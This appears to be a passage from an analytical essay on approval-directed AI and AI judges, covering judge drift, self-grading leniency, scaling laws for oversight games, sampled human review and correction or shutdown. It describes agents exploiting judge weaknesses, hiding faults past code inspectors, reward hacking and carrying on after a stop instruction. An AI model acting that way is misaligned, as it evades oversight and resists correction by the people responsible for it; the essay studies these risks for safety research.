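A judge that keeps learning can respond to tricks the agent discovers during training. If people regularly grade fresh samples of the agent's work and the judge learns from those grades, people can still notice mistakes and change the standard. Of the four arrangements, this is probably the closest to what Christiano had in mind.

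A 2018 issue of Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* summarizes a DeepMind research plan of this kind, by Jan Leike, in which a reward model and a policy learn at the same time from human evaluations. Simpler agents help people evaluate difficult work. For a fantasy novel, one agent could summarize the plot and another could assess the prose. People in this plan evaluate outcomes, whereas Hugh rates actions. Shah doubted that the plan would suit slow tasks such as teaching mathematics to children, where an outcome takes days or months to appear.

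If the judge learns from the agent's own results, as ARCO's grader does, its standard changes whenever that improves the fit to outcomes, and nobody has to approve the change. Christiano also wanted the agent's standards to stay open to revision, but only if Hugh approved each change. The judge and the agent could drift together while the grades stay high. A developer could detect this drift by comparing the current judge's grades with those of a saved copy of the original, but the comparison wouldn't show whether the drift was an improvement.

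### A model that grades itself

In Christiano's proposal, an action has to look good to both Arthur, the agent, and Hugh, the human overseer, so there are two chances to catch a mistake. A model that grades its own actions loses much of this protection. If it treats silently ignoring bad dates as correct behavior for an import tool, it will write an edit that hides garbled dates and then grade that edit highly.

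A model grading its own work may still catch errors on rereading that it missed while writing. DRACO's agent improved when it was its own judge, although its grading was lenient and became more so. In Wang's nearest equivalent, a frozen judge graded a 1.5-billion-parameter policy of the same size and family. On problems kept out of training, the judge accepted 78% of the policy's answers at the start and 99% by round 150, although the policy had become less accurate by then.

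If the grader is updated along with the agent, each round of training can accidentally change the grading standard. Freezing the grader prevents this, but the agent may then become too capable for it to judge well. Problems are most likely to go unnoticed when a model grades itself, because the grades show the developer only the model's assessment of its own work. An occasional check by a person, a test suite or an unrelated model would help a lot.

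### The case for a slightly stronger overseer

Shah gives the most direct argument that an imperfect overseer could be enough. An overseer would have to be extremely intelligent to give an agent the correct goal rather than one that looks correct but is slightly wrong. An overseer of actions may need to be only slightly smarter than the agent, because it can correct the agent whenever the agent makes a mistake or pushes a rule of thumb too far. Shah's condition is that the agent has no information hidden from the overseer, and the example of the copied function would violate it.

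Farquhar and colleagues add that evaluating a plan is easier than inventing and carrying one out. A judge might therefore be good enough even if its general ability only equals the agent's or is slightly lower.

Developers could strengthen AI judges in stages, using each generation of models to grade the next. *Approval directed agents* suggests that an agent could advise its human overseer on how to define a better overseer, help the human rate actions, or directly oversee a more powerful successor.

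Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the evader's rating is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

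Staged oversight succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage. The table applies the formula to a final system that is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. It assumes that skill at overseeing and skill at evading each rise by one point for every point of general ability. The overseer's head start is its lead over an evader of equal general ability.

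| Overseer's head start | One stage | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Adding stages makes failure more likely without a head start, and even with one, a second stage helps only a little and further stages start to hurt. The staged approach therefore depends heavily on evaluating being easier than evading, and whether it is varies by task.

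From curves fitted to their games, Engels and colleagues estimated that at a gap of 400 points, staged oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debates before a judge, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI. In the game most like the grading of coding agents, one model hides a fault in a program that still passes its original tests, and the other inspects the code. The estimated success rate for that game was 10.0%. All four rates fall further for stronger systems.

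The figures may be too pessimistic for current training, because the evaders in these games were told to get past the overseer and ordinary coding agents aren't. But an agent can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses without intending to. The policy that added up the pictures wrongly did so without being told to deceive anyone.

### The principal-agent objection

A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another, knows things the other doesn't, and may not do what the other would want. Farquhar and colleagues raise this problem for an overseer who relies on a stronger predictor. It also applies to other AI judges, including weak ones, because nobody reads most of their grades. The problem can arise even if the judge has no aims of its own, because if it consistently misreads one criterion, the agent will learn from the misreading.

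People have little choice but to delegate the grading because there are too many answers. In the experiments by Bhattarai and colleagues, the judge graded 2,048 answers in every round. A person who spent one minute on each would need 34 hours per round. People therefore only write the criteria or accept them. Where a language model also writes the rubrics, a person may have approved only the instructions to that model.

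Replacing the overseer with an AI judge and a rubric weakens the promise to lock in very few choices, because the rubric settles many questions in advance and the judge decides the rest as they arise. Revising a rubric is much easier than changing a goal that training has built into an agent, but the agent keeps any habits it learned from the old rubric until further training removes them.

Having a person review a sample of the answers could restore some human oversight. Christiano's later procedure sent about 1% of actions for possible review. Here, that would mean about 20 answers per round, or 20 minutes of work. If one answer in a thousand uses a certain trick, 20 random answers have a 2% chance of including it. Over a hundred rounds the chance rises to about 86%, but by then the agent may depend on the trick. The reviewer also has to recognize it. Christiano had a second learner choose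 which actions to challenge, which would find rare problems faster, but the developer would have to trust that learner too.

### An approver inside the agent

Byrnes instead looks for a version of approval-direction in human psychology, using the example of Alex, who greatly admires an honest person, again called Hugh. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval but wouldn't trick Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The trick might earn real praise later, but while planning it, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it.

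Byrnes attributes this to a hypothesized innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when they imagine someone they admire approving of them. Imagining Hugh helps Alex evaluate plans before acting. An AI judge used in training instead grades actions from outside, and nothing ensures that the trained agent consults an imagined judge when it plans.

One commenter on the post objected that no feedback corrects imagined approval if it diverges from what is good. The commenter also suggested that very clever people may prefer mathematics to philosophy or long-term strategy because others can verify their work in it. If so, human approval has the same limit as approval-directed AI, and the human example doesn't show that the limit can be overcome. Byrnes replied that his point was narrower, and that the imagined approval of a cartoon character could shape a physicist's conduct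 even though the character can't assess string theory.

In another reply, a commenter asked what would happen if an AI came to value the approval of a collective of its own copies, rather than that of people, and the collective's values drifted. Training a model on grades from itself or related models seems most likely to encourage this, although this is speculation. The same commenter proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated human can understand. The simulated human could then reject a plan if it still couldn't understand the idea behind it. This might make unfamiliar physics easier to judge, but it would also reward persuasive explanations.

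Byrnes's post offers a limited existence proof that a mind can care about someone's approval without trying to get it by deception. Byrnes says explicitly that the post contains no plan for building safe AI.

### Correction and shutdown

Training an agent on approval may not make it want approval, and even an agent that does want approval may not accept correction. Suppose a user tells the agent to stop halfway through the blank-date fix. An agent that has only learned habits that earned good grades might stop or carry on, depending on which habits the instruction triggers. An agent that wants good grades will stop if it expects a better grade for stopping, whereas an agent that accepts correction will stop even if it expects a worse one.

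The kind of pride Byrnes describes doesn't guarantee the third sort of behaviour either. He notes that people sometimes act on their self-image even when those they care about most will despise them for it. An AI with the same trait might follow its imagined overseer instead of the real one.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent shuts down because the user decides to reward shutting down. If an AI judge gives the reward instead, its rubric or its own judgement has to favour shutting down. A rubric that gives most of its marks for fixing a bug and none for obeying an instruction to stop would favour carrying on. Christiano also admitted that approval-direction doesn't explain how a reasoner could recognize that its own reasoning may be flawed and act cautiously. It leaves that problem to the human overseer. If a model replaces the human, the problem passes to the model, which may be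 no better than the agent at recognizing flaws in its own reasoning.

Experiments could show whether step-by-step approval makes agents easier to correct, but none of the papers on MONA, SWE-TRACE, ARCO, Dr.Credit and DRACO compares how step-judged and outcome-trained agents respond to correction or shutdown. The main MONA experiments measured reward hacking, and the other papers concentrate on how well agents perform their tasks.

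It wouldn't be hard to design a test of how step grades affect an agent's response to interruptions. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one on step grades alone and the other on final results, then interrupt both at random steps with an instruction to stop or change course. Neither kind of training should include interruptions, or the test would measure only whether the agents had learned to obey them. The agents would also need to be about equally good at the tasks, since an agent that is already stuck loses little by stopping.
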